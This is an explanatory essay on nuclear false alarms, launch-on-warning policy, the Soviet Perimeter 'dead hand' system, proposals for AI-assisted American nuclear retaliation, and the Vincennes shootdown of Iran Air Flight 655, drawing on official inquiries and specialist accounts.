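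Newspapers reported that someone had loaded the wrong training tape. Hartinger (1980), NORAD's commander, told the Air Force chief of staff that four months of tests had failed to reproduce the precise fault. He left open whether a person, a computer or both had caused it. The GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), an audit for Congress, confirms only that test data entered the live computers by mistake. NORAD had earlier asked for a separate computer for testing but did not get one because funds were lacking. After the alarm, it got a separate test site for $16 million.

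### June 1980: twos in place of zeros

At about 2:26 a.m. on 3 June 1980, SAC's display showed two submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States. Eighteen seconds later it showed more. SAC's staff telephoned NORAD, which had no sign of a launch. The duty controller still sent the bomber crews to start their engines, because bombers on the ground have only a few minutes to escape. The display cleared, then showed missiles from the Soviet Union, and some time later the Pentagon's screens showed submarine-launched missiles.

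According to Hart and Goldwater, every command post had decided within minutes that the data were wrong. The sensors had detected nothing, the numbers did not follow any pattern a real attack would produce, and the command posts were seeing different things. Arbatov and colleagues say the all-clear came after three minutes.

The Pentagon's duty officer called a threat assessment conference to end the incident formally, but this automatically started preparations for an attack. As a result, the Pacific Command's airborne command post took off after NORAD's commander had already confirmed that there was no threat, and it stayed in the air for several hours.

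The fault was in the equipment that sent NORAD's conclusions to the other command posts. NORAD tested the lines by constantly sending a filler message in the format of a real attack warning, with zeros for the number of missiles. A faulty circuit replaced some of the zeros with 2s at random, and NORAD's staff could not see what their system was sending.

On 6 June NORAD ran the equipment in the same configuration to find the fault, and the false attack reappeared. The bomber crews started their engines again. The GAO's audit lists this as another threat assessment conference, but the White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), written that day, says the alarm stayed below that level. The senators do not list one either, so the audit is probably mistaken.

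In July 1980, Defense Secretary Harold Brown told President Carter that NORAD had been unable to make the suspected circuit fail again. Carter wrote an exclamation mark beside the sentence. The senators nevertheless accepted that a circuit had failed, and popular accounts blame a 46-cent chip, as the GAO still did in 1985, together with lax test procedures. Whichever part failed, the message format allowed one small fault to look like an attack. NORAD changed the format and added a screen showing its outgoing messages. SAC told its duty officer to compare NORAD's warnings with the sensors' data, under most conditions, before alerting the bombers.

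Hart and Goldwater concluded that the United States had not been close to nuclear war, because people had corrected the machine's mistake at every step. That seems fair for those two days, but the political scientist Scott Sagan objects that the same alarms could have turned out worse during a crisis, or if the Soviet Union had been testing missiles. In both American cases, officers could also easily check the alarm against working sensors, which showed no attack, whereas Petrov's alarm came from the sensors themselves.

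### Petrov's alarm and the Norwegian rocket

In September 1983, Petrov's independent check on the warning came from a group of operators who had seen no missiles. By his own account, he became certain that the warning was false only after 23 minutes, when nothing had exploded. Waiting to see whether anything explodes takes most of a missile's flight time, so a government that means to launch before impact cannot rely on it.

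Ryabikhin's description of the Russian warning system helps explain Petrov's position. The designers planned a visual channel that would let an operator help evaluate the satellite data, but later removed it. They argued that highly qualified professionals had written and tested the algorithm, while an operator had less training and might be emotional. The system raises the threat level automatically. The operator reports the change on a separate channel and may argue that the warning is an error and should not be passed on. Ryabikhin does not say when these rules applied, but Petrov made this kind of argument in his telephone call.

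Whether Petrov prevented a nuclear war depends on what the Soviet leadership would have done with the alert. The blog romeosquared.eu (2021) argues that Petrov could not have saved the world, because that would have required a Soviet plan to launch on warning. It relies on the work of Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Russian nuclear forces. Podvig (2019), in *Does Russia have a launch-on-warning posture?*, says that around 1970, after an internal dispute known as the "small civil war", the Soviet Union chose to absorb an attack and then retaliate. Its hardened silos would have suited that plan, since Podvig estimates that a missile could launch 2.5 to 3 minutes after its silo had withstood a nuclear strike.

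Other specialists disagree. Arbatov and colleagues write that both superpowers treated launch on warning as their main option during the Cold War, and the Federation of American Scientists describes the Soviet command system as built for it. Blair argued that it became central once Soviet warning systems improved. In 1970 the chief Soviet arms negotiator told the Americans that new warning systems would let governments launch their silo-based missiles before an enemy strike landed. His statement shows that Soviet officials had considered launch on warning, but not that they had adopted it. The National Security Archive calls Soviet strategy "largely undocumented". Petrov did keep a false report of an attack from reaching people who might have acted on it, but the claim that he saved the world will remain unproven at least until Moscow opens its files.

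The alarm of 25 January 1995 is harder to reconstruct, though the rocket itself is well known.

The rocket was a Black Brant XII, an American research rocket launched from the Norwegian island of Andøya. According to American experts cited by Arbatov and colleagues, Russian officials had received notice of the launch in good time, but it never reached the radar operators. The operators mistook the signal for a missile from an American submarine, the kind of attack that leaves the least time to respond, and reported it up the chain of command.

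Three people could then have taken part in a decision. Ryabikhin says that the president, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff each have a "nuclear briefcase", and that permission to use nuclear weapons requires a code from at least two of them. But the Federation of American Scientists says that the General Staff holds the launch codes and could start an attack without the politicians, which would make the briefcases a weaker safeguard than Ryabikhin suggests.

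The notice of the launch should have been the independent check. Without it, the Russians had to watch where the rocket went. According to Arbatov and colleagues, who give no other timings, the military command recognised the rocket as harmless only several minutes before a decision on retaliation was due. They attribute the most famous detail, that the president's briefcase was activated for the first time, to Western analysts and the media, and do not confirm it. Dvorkin doubts that any sensible head of state would launch on a report of one missile or a few. If Dvorkin is right, the danger in 1995 was smaller than the story suggests, but avoiding a launch still depended on one person making a sensible decision within a few minutes.

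### What one alarm is worth

Warning officers see far more false signals than these four. Hart and Goldwater counted 3,703 routine missile display conferences in 1979 and the first half of 1980. They counted another 147 conferences, about one every four days, on detections that might have threatened North America.

Because real attacks are so rare, even an accurate sensor can give mostly false alarms. Suppose, for illustration, that each time officers consult a sensor, the chance that an attack is under way is 1 in 10,000. The sensor detects 99% of attacks, and when there is no attack it gives a false alarm 0.1% of the time. Over a million such occasions, it would detect 99 of 100 attacks and give about 1,000 false alarms. The chance that any one alarm was real would therefore be 99 in about 1,099, or 9%.

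A second sensor of the same quality that fails for unrelated reasons would confirm 98 of the 99 real alarms and repeat only 1 of the 1,000 false ones. Two alarms would therefore mean a 99% chance of attack. If the second sensor stayed silent, the chance would drop to about 1 in 1,000.

The gain disappears quickly if the two sensors can fail together:

| Share of the first sensor's false alarms that a common fault also causes in the second | Chance of attack after two alarms |
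|---|---|
| None | 99% |
| One in ten | 49% |
| Half | 16% |
| All | 9% |

The false warnings of 1979 and 1980 came from faults in the computers and communications that carried the sensors' results, where one error can affect everything on the screen. The McDonnell Douglas analysts called the chance of matching false alarms from two systems that measure different phenomena "infinitesimal", which may be true of a heat sensor and a radar but does not account for faults in the equipment that carries their results. In November 1979, SAC and the Pentagon were both looking at NORAD's data, so their agreement was not independent confirmation. The June 1980 fault was easier to spot because it produced random numbers, whereas the November data simulated an attack and were presumably more convincing.

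By the American figures, the radars that serve as the second sensor would confirm a satellite's warning 10 to 15 minutes later. That confirmation would raise the probability that the attack is real from 9% to 99%, but waiting for it would take at least 10 of the 18 minutes available for assessment, conferences and a decision.

If leaders in a crisis think the chance of attack is 1 in 100 instead of 1 in 10,000, the same single alarm raises it to 91%. The arithmetic is correct, but the 1 in 100 is a judgement about an enemy, made under stress. Arbatov and colleagues add that a government may make its sensors more sensitive in a crisis to avoid missing an attack. It would then get more false alarms just when its leaders were most inclined to believe them.

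### Why governments keep the option

Several American leaders have disliked launch on warning but left it in place. George W. Bush said as a candidate that keeping so many weapons on high alert might create "unacceptable risks" of accidental launch. Barack Obama called for a smaller role for launch under attack, which the Joint Chiefs defined the same way as launch on warning. Neither changed the posture, and the National Security Archive found it still in force in 2019. The Archive also interpreted Vladimir Putin's remarks of October 2018 as a strong sign that Russia has a similar posture. These assessments are dated, and a posture can change without an announcement.

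The best argument for being able to launch on warning is that it may deter the attack that would require it. An attacker who aims at silos must assume they will be empty when the warheads arrive. Harold Brown wrote in 1970, before he became defence secretary, that this would make an attack on the Minuteman fields "a relatively risky and unattractive" proposition. The argument matters more for Russia, which according to Arbatov and colleagues keeps most of its strategic nuclear strength in silos. Its mobile missiles, which are meant to survive by moving, spend most of their time in fixed shelters.

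Submarine missiles could also destroy much of the ground-based warning and command network early in an attack, and a president who waits might be dead or out of contact when it is time to retaliate. The Soviet Union built Perimeter to address the same danger to its own command.

Supporters also say that a government can have the capability to launch on warning without depending on it. In his directive on nuclear war planning, Ronald Reagan said that the United States would not rely on launch on warning in an "irrevocable manner", but should leave Soviet planners very unsure of what it would do. The RAND analysts of 1975 wanted the capability as a deterrent and advised against announcing it. They did not think the survival of the silos was important enough to justify committing to launch on warning.

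Blair's experience suggests that this distinction is hard to maintain. He practised launch on warning about a hundred times between 1972 and 1974, and said that the whole force and command system was geared to its timing. A president may regard it as one option among several, but would hear about an attack from people who had trained to launch on warning.

Odom criticized the plan while working in the White House in 1979, weeks before the November alarm. He thought the warning systems were not good enough to establish that the silos were under attack. The planned strike would hit empty Soviet silos, and if a larger American strike followed within minutes, explosions from the first could destroy the second's warheads. Pentagon analysts had objected the year before that a president could decide within a few minutes to retaliate but "shouldn't, as a matter of policy, have to do so". Missiles,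 unlike bombers, also can't be recalled after launch.

The 1981 report weakens the argument about command. Leaders have most reason to fear waiting when nearby submarines attack the command network, but the report found too little time to launch on warning in that case. Launch on warning works best against a large attack by land-based missiles, which leaves longer to decide. However, the attacked country's own submarines at sea would survive such an attack and could retaliate later.

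### Dropping the option or lowering the alert

Dvorkin proposed in 2015 that the American and Russian presidents jointly give up launch on warning and stop holding military exercises for it. He argued that this would not weaken deterrence, because both countries have forces that can survive a first strike. Neither side could verify the other's promise at first, which he compared to their existing, also unverifiable, promises not to aim missiles at each other. Once relations improved, the two countries could lower the readiness of their missiles in stages and verify it under New START, the arms treaty then in force.

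The two steps have different weaknesses. The first leaves the missiles ready to fire, so a president could break the promise within minutes. Its main effect would be on habits. Crews would stop rehearsing a launch before impact, and officers would stop expecting the president to order one.

The second step is de-alerting, which means making missiles physically slower to launch. Arbatov and colleagues favour it because it allows more time for a decision and removes the chance that a false alarm leads to an immediate launch. They also think it would reinforce itself, since Russia would have less need to launch on warning if American missiles could no longer strike at short notice.

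The main objection to taking missiles off alert is that a crisis could set off a race to put them back on. Suppose two countries each need 24 hours to ready their missiles. One starts at noon, and the other notices and starts at six in the evening. For six hours the next day, only the first country has its missiles ready. Each government therefore has a reason to start at the first sign of trouble, and each may take the other's preparations for the start of an attack. European governments faced the same problem in the 1914 crisis, as they decided when to mobilize their armies.

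How serious this is depends on what a country could gain from those six hours. If all of its opponent's weapons were in silos, it might hope to destroy them and escape retaliation. If the opponent also had submarines at sea that the country could not find, the head start would be of little use, and the slower government could keep talking without much added risk. De-alerting is therefore safest for silo missiles, provided enough submarines stay on patrol and can still receive an order after an attack. It is a greater sacrifice for Russia than for the United States as long as Russia depends more on its silos.

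Ryabikhin does not propose de-alerting, but he goes further than most of its supporters in limiting what a warning can justify. He argues that even a warhead landing on Russian territory would not justify a massive retaliatory strike, because it could result from a mistake, an exercise gone wrong or a terrorist act. A government that accepted this would need to know who had attacked it and why before it responded, and it could not learn that from satellites or radars.

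## Perimeter and the delegation of nuclear retaliation

Leaders have less reason to act on a doubtful missile warning if they trust that their country could still retaliate after an attack. By the late 1970s Soviet leaders were losing that trust, because an American strike on Moscow might kill everyone with the authority to order a response. Soviet engineers built Perimeter, often called the Dead Hand, as a backup command system for that case.

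### A strike on the leadership

David Hoffman, who wrote the history *The Dead Hand*, told Daily Kos (2009) that Soviet leaders began to fear "decapitation" as NATO prepared to put Pershing II missiles in Europe. Former Soviet officials gave similar accounts in testimony collected for the Pentagon in *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, 1995), which includes some of the best first-hand evidence about Perimeter. One record, *Interview with Colonel General* (1992), covers a conversation with Varfolomei Korobushin, a former deputy chief of staff of the Strategic Rocket Forces. Vitalii Kataev, a former Communist Party defence official who joined the conversation, said that the Pershings could not reach most Soviet missiles, so their only possible target was the leadership in Moscow.

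Korobushin was proud of how fast the normal system worked. Radar would confirm an attack from the United States about 14 minutes before impact, and an order took 13 seconds to reach every launch site, which left the leaders more than 10 minutes to decide. But Soviet command was so centralised that losing the top leadership and the central command post could have prevented any retaliation, according to *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*, a chapter from a reference book on Russian forces.

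That weakness gave the leaders a reason to fire early. Viktor Surikov, a former deputy director of a Soviet missile institute, told Hines and colleagues that well-informed leaders did not believe their missiles and communications could survive an attack well enough for an effective response, so the basic Soviet plan was to strike first. Korobushin denied this and said the plan was to launch once sensors had detected an attack, though under either plan the missiles would have launched before any American warhead landed.

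### How it reportedly works

Most popular accounts of Perimeter derive from a 2009 article in *Wired* magazine. Its author, Thompson, in *Russians had an actual Doomsday Machine*, drew on Valery Yarynich, a Soviet rocket officer who helped build the system. Other writers have quoted and extended Thompson's account, which gives roughly this sequence:

1. A senior official switches the system on during a crisis. Korobushin also said that it is normally off.
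2. Sensors look for signs of a nuclear explosion on Soviet soil. The article, as quoted in IEEE Spectrum's *Russia's Doomsday Device Supposedly Still Active and Being Upgraded*, lists seismic, radiation and air pressure sensors.
3. If they find signs of one, the system checks its links to the General Staff's war room. If the links work and somewhere between 15 minutes and an hour passes with no further sign of attack, it leaves the decision to the surviving officials.
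4. If the links are dead, launch authority passes to whoever is on duty in a protected bunker, according to a passage quoted in the class blog *The Doomsday Machine* (2009). Field (2019), in *Strangelove redux*, describes a crew of three officers.
5. The crew launches command rockets, which carry radio transmitters instead of warheads and send launch orders to the surviving nuclear missiles.

*The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces* adds that the supreme commander must have authorised this kind of retaliation in advance, probably early in the conflict. With this predelegated authority, a command centre can launch with its own codes, but only if it has lost contact with the commander and sensors have recorded nuclear explosions on national territory.

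The chapter says the command rockets would transmit for 20 to 50 minutes as they flew over the missile fields, and that missiles in silos could launch without their crews. According to Korobushin, the command rockets' silos could withstand a pressure of 240 kilograms per square centimetre, compared with somewhat over 100 for ordinary Soviet missiles.

Blair (1993) describes a 1984 exercise in which the Soviet Union tested this last step. A radio station in the Moscow military district sent a launch order to a command rocket at the Kapustin Yar test site. The rocket relayed the order from space to an SS-18 missile in Kazakhstan, which flew to a test area in Kamchatka.

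### Was it fully automatic?

Blair called Perimeter a "doomsday machine" because its missiles could fire without local crews. This automation starts only after the order has been sent, and the dispute is over whether a person has to send it.

Korobushin said in December 1992 that a combination of light, radioactivity and overpressure would launch the command rockets, with "no need for anyone to push a button". Nine months later Surikov told Hines that he and his staff had designed a trigger of this kind, using seismic, light and radiation sensors, and that two of his superiors had approved it. Marshal Akhromeev, apparently while he was chief of the General Staff, then rejected it on the advice of Korobushin, a general he trusted.

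Surikov is the more convincing witness, because a designer has little reason to invent the rejection of his own work. Korobushin was trying to persuade an American that plans to attack Soviet leaders would have been futile, and he may have described the design as if it had entered service. Neither interview is conclusive, because both records come from notes, not recordings.

*The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces* supports Surikov. It says the command rockets were originally meant to launch automatically unless a stop order arrived within a set time. The planners rejected this, partly because they might be unable to stop the process once it had begun, and "by all indications" the automatic version never entered service. But according to the chapter's notes, almost no public information exists on Russian command and control, and the chapter relies mostly on Blair, with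 some help from Yarynich.

The journalism adds little independent support, because outlets that repeat Yarynich's account are not additional sources. ABC News' *Russia's 'Doomsday Machine' Still Ready for Action* also reports that the machine was not totally automatic, but it was summarising Thompson's article.

Perimeter was probably semi-automatic. Machines checked the conditions, a crew in a bunker decided whether to send the order, and the remaining steps could run without people. The evidence comes from a handful of former insiders, one of whom flatly contradicts this account, so a Soviet document could still overturn it.

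There is even less evidence about the system today. According to Ryabikhin, the Russian defence ministry's website says it was introduced in 1986, and the commander of the Strategic Rocket Forces, Sergei Karakayev, told a newspaper in 2011 that it was still on combat duty. Reader Supported News' *Never Give Artificial Intelligence the Nuclear Codes* reports that a former commander said in 2018 that it had "even been improved". Neither commander's statement explains who or what would now send the order. Ryabikhin also mentions a claim that the system uses artificial intelligence, but calls it unconfirmed.

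### The argument that it buys time

In a passage quoted in WarfareSims' *Perimeter, again*, Thompson's sources Yarynich and Zheleznyakov said Perimeter was meant to stop an overeager Soviet leader from launching too soon. Zheleznyakov said the point was "to cool down all these hotheads".

Without Perimeter, a Soviet leader warned of a possible missile attack has to launch within minutes or risk dying before he can give the order. With it, he can switch the system on and wait, because the crew in the bunker can retaliate after his death if the attack is real. If the warning is false, nothing explodes and he switches the system off. He no longer has to decide before the missiles arrive, which gives him far more time than any faster radar could.

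Perimeter also relieves a leader of some of the pressure of deciding alone. The National Security Archive's *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* (2009) recounts a general's memory of a 1972 exercise in which Leonid Brezhnev had to push a button. Brezhnev "trembled" and asked the defence minister whether it was definitely an exercise. Yarynich told Thompson that Perimeter would "remove unique responsibility" from politicians and the military.

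The argument is sound but incomplete, because Perimeter also adds a new way to start a nuclear war by mistake. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a serious crisis carries a 2% chance of a convincing false warning, and that leaders would launch on such a warning one time in ten without Perimeter and one time in fifty with it. Perimeter then cuts the risk of a mistaken launch on warning from 0.2% to 0.04%, so it makes the crisis safer only if its own chance of a mistaken launch is below 0.16%, or about 1 in 600. Its supporters would need to know how much it calms leaders and how often it would launch by mistake, and none of these accounts gives a figure for either.

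There is little sign that Perimeter calmed the leaders. None of the accounts describes a leader who held back because it existed. Korobushin, who was responsible for the rocket forces' control systems, still said that everything was built around launching before impact. Perhaps the leaders were glad to have a backup but did not trust it enough to wait for impact.

### Secrecy, misreading and the last crew

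Yarynich thought that Moscow had undermined the system by hiding it. In a West Hawaii Today article (2012), he called the secrecy "utter stupidity" because Perimeter could only deter an adversary who knew about it. His objection applies to deterrence but not to Perimeter's other purpose, which was to let Soviet leaders wait more calmly. That only required the leaders to know that the system existed. But an American planner who had never heard of it could go on believing that killing those leaders would prevent retaliation. Korobushin complained about such a plan, Presidential Directive 59, a White House statement of nuclear strategy that press accounts linked to early attacks on the Soviet leadership.

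The conditions could also be met when no country had launched a deliberate attack. Requiring both an explosion and a loss of contact would block many ordinary faults. An earthquake might shake the seismic sensors but would not produce radiation, and a cut cable would not produce an explosion. However, a single nuclear explosion near Moscow, whether from an accident, a terrorist bomb or a stray missile, could meet both conditions at once, which makes the two checks much less useful, as with the warning sensors. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, a Washington advocacy group, warned that such a system could turn one accident into a nuclear holocaust.

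Another safeguard is that the system is on only in a crisis. Kataev's department considered all of the early 1980s a "pre-wartime period" and organised night shifts so that somebody was always on duty. If Perimeter had existed by then, a nervous leadership might have kept it on for years. Accidents are also more dangerous in a crisis, since troops are moving weapons and communications are overloaded.

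Unlike a president who has a few minutes before impact, the crew would not face a deadline set by an incoming missile, but they would know almost nothing. Losing contact with Moscow could mean that the leaders were dead, or that they were alive and trying to arrange a ceasefire. The crew could not ask which was true or receive an order to stop. None of the accounts suggests that the crew could choose a limited response. Korobushin described a launch of every remaining missile and said that Soviet forces never practiced selective strikes.

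The main reason to have a crew is that it could refuse to launch. Petrov had doubted a warning and reported a fault, but he could check with other operators and was not being asked to launch anything. The officers in the bunker would have seen sensor reports of nuclear explosions and lost contact with all their superiors, and their job existed for exactly this situation. They would need remarkable independence to conclude that the machine was wrong.

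A government can delegate retaliation without a machine like Perimeter. O'Brien, a weapons analyst, suggests sending American submarines to sea with a "letter of last resort". British submarines already carry one, with sealed instructions from the prime minister that the captain opens only if the government appears to have been destroyed. A submarine that the enemy cannot find has days to listen for signs of a surviving government, whereas Perimeter's crew might have to act before another strike reached the command rockets or the remaining silos. However, the letter does nothing to stop a rogue or mistaken captain, and its author still decides before knowing the facts.

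### The proposal for an American dead hand

In 2019 two American deterrence specialists, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, proposed that the United States might need its own version of Perimeter. They argued that new Russian and Chinese weapons are taking away the president's time to decide, and quoted a RAND engineer who said a hypersonic cruise missile might arrive six minutes after launch. Lowther also co-wrote, with Cimbala, the account of attack time compression given earlier.

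They considered four remedies:

- Build forces that could better survive a first strike, for instance by putting missiles on roads and railways.
- Strike first when intelligence shows that an attack is imminent.
- Station missiles near the adversary, so that its leaders also have less time and agree to negotiate.
- Have the president choose responses in advance, and let AI detect an attack, select the matching response and direct the forces.

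*America Needs a "Dead Hand"* makes a more qualified case than its title suggests. It concedes that AI is "no panacea" and that a system cannot learn nuclear war through repeated play, as a program learns Go. It also says that which option America picks is not its primary concern.

The American proposal notes that its system, unlike Perimeter, would act on its own assessment of incoming weapons without waiting for an explosion. This removes the best argument for Perimeter, that a leader can wait out a false alarm. Under the American proposal, a false alarm could lead to a launch. The president would have more time to think in peacetime but could no longer make the decision during an attack.

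O'Brien (2019), in *Whither Skynet*, argues that the new weapons have changed little. Over long distances, he says, Russia's Avangard glide vehicle is slower than an ordinary intercontinental missile, which gives the president more warning. Its impact point is harder to predict, but the president would still know roughly how many were coming. The Poseidon nuclear torpedo can threaten ports but can't reach an inland command post in Nebraska. He admits that cruise missiles off the coast endanger Washington, but says they have done so for decades.

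This last point is weaker than the others. An old danger can still leave a president with no time, as the Pentagon concluded in 1981 about submarine attacks. But AI would not help much here either. The weapons that most worry Lowther and McGiffin are the ones that evade detection, and software cannot choose a response to a missile that no sensor has detected.

O'Brien also doubts that software could cope with the data in a real crisis. An adversary would feed false information to American sensors beforehand and attack the sensors and communications once fighting began, whereas in Go both players can see every piece on the board. He prefers mobile command posts, backup communications and a presidential aircraft that can refuel in the air, all of which give a human decision-maker more time.

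The political scientist Michael Horowitz told Field that developers would have to train an early-warning algorithm on simulated data because no country has attacked another with nuclear missiles. He also worried about automation bias, in which "the Petrov of the future doesn't use his judgment". But his main argument was that the United States would not build the system because it was confident it could retaliate after an attack. Lowther and McGiffin reply that a second strike means there has already been a first one. That is true, but launching on warning does not stop the incoming warheads, and a dead hand prevents deaths from a first strike only if it deters the attack.

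Lowther (2019), in *The Big and Urgent Task of Revitalizing Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications*, complained that critics had attacked a straw man. He said AI was one of four options, and that sceptics demanded perfection from machines but not from people, who also make mistakes under stress. In his view, layers of safeguards had kept the United States from nuclear miscalculations and mistakes, and any AI system would need the same. This is a fair reply to anyone who compares AI with an ideal president, but it does not address the objection that a person can notice when the situation differs from what the plan assumed.

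*America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever*, a 2024 follow-up by the same authors in War on the Rocks, describes the design in more detail. After taking office, the president would work through possible attacks with advisers and choose a response to each. In manual mode, the system would process the warning data faster and remind the president of the choice that best fitted the attack. In automatic mode, it would match the attack to the closest scenario and authorise the response itself. The system would not be secret, as the president could switch to automatic mode during a crisis and tell the adversary.

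Manual mode has considerable merit. According to the paper, presidents do not take part in the regular nuclear command exercises, so a real attack would be "on-the-job training at its worst". A president who had worked through the scenarios would probably decide better in the same few minutes. That benefit comes mostly from the rehearsal, which requires neither AI nor a dead hand.

Automatic mode has more serious problems. Data would move forward only if several differently designed algorithms agreed, and a person would step in if they disagreed. But a fault in the data can make all the algorithms produce the same error, because they read the same data. In November 1979, test data entered the live system, and even well-designed algorithms might all have reported an attack. The proposal would also keep the existing rule that radar must confirm what the satellites report. That would catch many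 such errors, but waiting for radar uses up the time the system is supposed to save, especially against the fastest weapons.

Matching an attack to the "closest" scenario is also risky, because some scenario will always be the closest, even if it is a poor match. If the president had planned for a strike by 10 missiles and another by 500, an accidental launch of three would be closest to the first. Unless the designers set a minimum standard for a match, the software would authorise a response to an event that nobody had considered.

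Lowther and McGiffin say their design does not give AI the authority to decide, because the president has made every choice beforehand. That is hard to accept for automatic mode, because the software would still determine whether an attack was happening and which of the president's choices applied. Automatic mode would also be hard to reconcile with the American pledge to keep AI out of key nuclear decisions. Horowitz (2026) lists this pledge alongside similar ones from France, China and Britain.

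## Air defence errors by the USS Vincennes and the Patriot batteries

Lowther and McGiffin's automatic mode is only a proposal, but since the 1980s American air defence crews have had weapons that can choose a target and fire at it without an order. Two of these systems, the Aegis on the cruiser USS Vincennes and the Army's Patriot, helped cause the unintended deaths of almost 300 people. The Vincennes crew misread data that were mostly right, while the Patriot crews trusted data that were wrong.

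### Why automation began with air defence

An aircraft or missile can cross a defended area in minutes or seconds, and several may arrive together. Suppose a ship's radar detects six missiles 100 seconds before impact, and the last interceptor has to launch 25 seconds before impact. If an operator takes 15 seconds to assess and approve each shot, the ship can engage only five missiles in the 75 seconds available. The sixth gets through even if every interceptor hits its target. Software that needs one second per target could engage all six with more than a minute left.

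A single ballistic missile can also be too fast for a person. Hawley (2017), in *Patriot Wars*, writes that engaging one is too complex and too short of time for a human to take part in every step. Hawley is a psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who began working on Patriot in the late 1970s. He describes a range of control from manual operation to full autonomy, and Patriot's two modes fall between those extremes:

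| Mode | What the operator does | If the operator does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | Identifies the target, aims and fires | The weapon holds fire |
| Semi-automatic (Patriot) | Approves each engagement that the computer prepares | The weapon holds fire |
| Automatic (Patriot) | Watches, and can halt an engagement or abort a missile in flight | The weapon fires |
| Fully autonomous | Cannot intervene | The weapon fires |

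Crews also improvise settings between manual and automatic control. On the day of the Vincennes disaster, one of the ship's close-in guns was in automatic mode with "hold fire" switched on, so it could follow a target but not shoot. The missiles that hit the airliner were under much closer human control. The crew had to identify the target, select the weapon and authorise the launch, and the captain himself turned the firing key.

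### Iran Air Flight 655

On the morning of 3 July 1988, the Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off for Dubai from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran's air force also used. About seven minutes later Captain Will Rogers fired two missiles at it, killing some 290 people. The main source is the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty. His team could compare the crew's memories with tapes from Aegis, the system that connected the ship's radar, computers and missiles.

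| Time (GMT) | What Aegis recorded | What the crew did or reported |
|---|---|---|
| 06:47 | 47 nautical miles away, 900 feet | Labelled the aircraft "unknown, assumed enemy" |
| 06:50 | 34 miles, 6,160 feet | Reported a military transponder code and an F-14 fighter |
| 06:51 | 29 miles, 7,000 feet | Told the regional commander they would fire at 20 miles |
| 06:52 | 20 miles, about 10,000 feet | Rogers held fire |
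| 06:53 | 16 miles, then 14; 11,230 feet, then 12,000 | Began to report that the aircraft was descending |
| 06:54:05 | about 12 miles, 12,400 feet | Rogers turned the firing key |
| 06:54:43 | 8 miles, 13,500 feet | The first missile hit |

The airliner was first labelled a presumed enemy under a standing order that covered every aircraft leaving Iran. The ship's computer had an automatic rule for identifying enemies, but it applied only to aircraft flying very high and at 1,150 knots or more. The airliner never flew much faster than 380 knots.

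The crew mistook Flight 655 for a fighter because of an error with a transponder reader. Aircraft answer radio queries with a code, and Flight 655 sent only an ordinary code in a mode that civil and military aircraft share. The ship's identification supervisor read these codes with a separate device that covered a small area, which he had to move by hand to follow the aircraft. He left it over Bandar Abbas for almost 90 seconds. Fogarty concluded that the code the supervisor read could have come from a military aircraft on the ground there, with unusual atmospheric conditions carrying the signal to the ship.

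The supervisor announced a possible F-14, and another crew member labelled the aircraft "F-14" on the large screen that the senior officers shared. The supervisor's guess now appeared beside the radar data. An officer jumped up and said that the aircraft might be a commercial flight. Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge him, but nobody resolved the question.

Rogers had reasons to believe the aircraft was a fighter. Iran had moved F-14s to Bandar Abbas the week before, and intelligence had warned of an attack over the 4 July weekend. A year earlier an Iraqi aircraft had mistakenly attacked another American warship, the USS Stark. The approaching aircraft was slightly off the centre of its air corridor and did not answer the ship's warnings. But five of those warnings went out on a military frequency. The others, on the international distress frequency, identified the aircraft by course and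 speed, which its pilots might not have recognised as their own. Fogarty thought the pilots were probably too busy with their climb to be listening.

In the last minute, the crew told Rogers that the aircraft was descending towards the ship and speeding up, although it had climbed continuously since take-off. The report came mainly from the tactical information coordinator, a petty officer who repeated it at every gap in the conversation and was eventually shouting. Two doctors whom Fogarty consulted suggested "scenario fulfilment" as an explanation, in which a person under stress who is already convinced of a story unconsciously alters new facts to fit it.

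Fogarty also offered a simpler explanation, that the petty officer read out the range and others heard it as the altitude. This is plausible because the aircraft was at about 12,400 feet when it was 12 miles away, so calling out "twelve, eleven, ten" as it came closer would have sounded like reporting a dive. The doctors inferred their account from testimony, and the tapes cannot show which explanation is right.

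### How long Rogers had, and what he could have checked

Aegis detected the airliner about seven minutes before Rogers turned the key. By Fogarty's count, Rogers first heard of it as a possible threat 3 minutes and 40 seconds before he decided, so detection and assessment had used up nearly half the time. General George Crist, who reviewed the inquiry, thought Rogers really had less than a minute to decide, as the aircraft came within ten miles. At that range the ship's defences became less effective, and an F-14 might be able to attack with missiles.

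Rogers spent much of the available time dealing with the gunboats. One of his two main guns had jammed, and the ship was turning so hard at 30 knots that books and equipment fell off the desks. He relied on an air-warfare officer beside him, who passed on the report that the aircraft was descending. The officer did not check the report, although the small display in front of him showed the correct altitude. The officer later said that he had no reason to doubt the crew and had to make a "split second recommendation".

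Rogers had chosen this officer because he was the best on the ship at air defence. The change left the officer's usual post, where he might have caught the error, to a less experienced man who struggled even to authorise the missiles. The tapes show him repeatedly pressing the wrong button, while another operator asked more than 20 times for permission to switch on the guidance radar.

The regional commander approved the shot on condition that the ship warned the aircraft first. He had no usable live data link to the ship, so he relied solely on what the Vincennes told him and was no better able to catch the mistake.

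The captain of the frigate USS Sides, about 18 miles away, judged the same aircraft no threat to his own ship. He had noticed that it was at 11,000 feet, was not emitting a fighter's radar signals and would not pass close to him. Two of his crew identified the flight as a civilian one carrying pilgrims, although the officer they said they told did not remember hearing it. The captain's decision was easier because the aircraft was not flying towards the Sides and his ship was not under fire, but it shows that the available evidence did not have to lead to the conclusion that the aircraft was a fighter.

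Fogarty found that Aegis had worked as designed, and that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on its data. This largely supports the view that the disaster was a failure of command under time pressure, although the equipment made that failure easier. The transponder reader did not follow the aircraft it was meant to read, and the shared screens could not show altitude. An arrow beside the aircraft on the screen, showing whether it was climbing or descending, might have let the crew see within a second that the petty officer was wrong.

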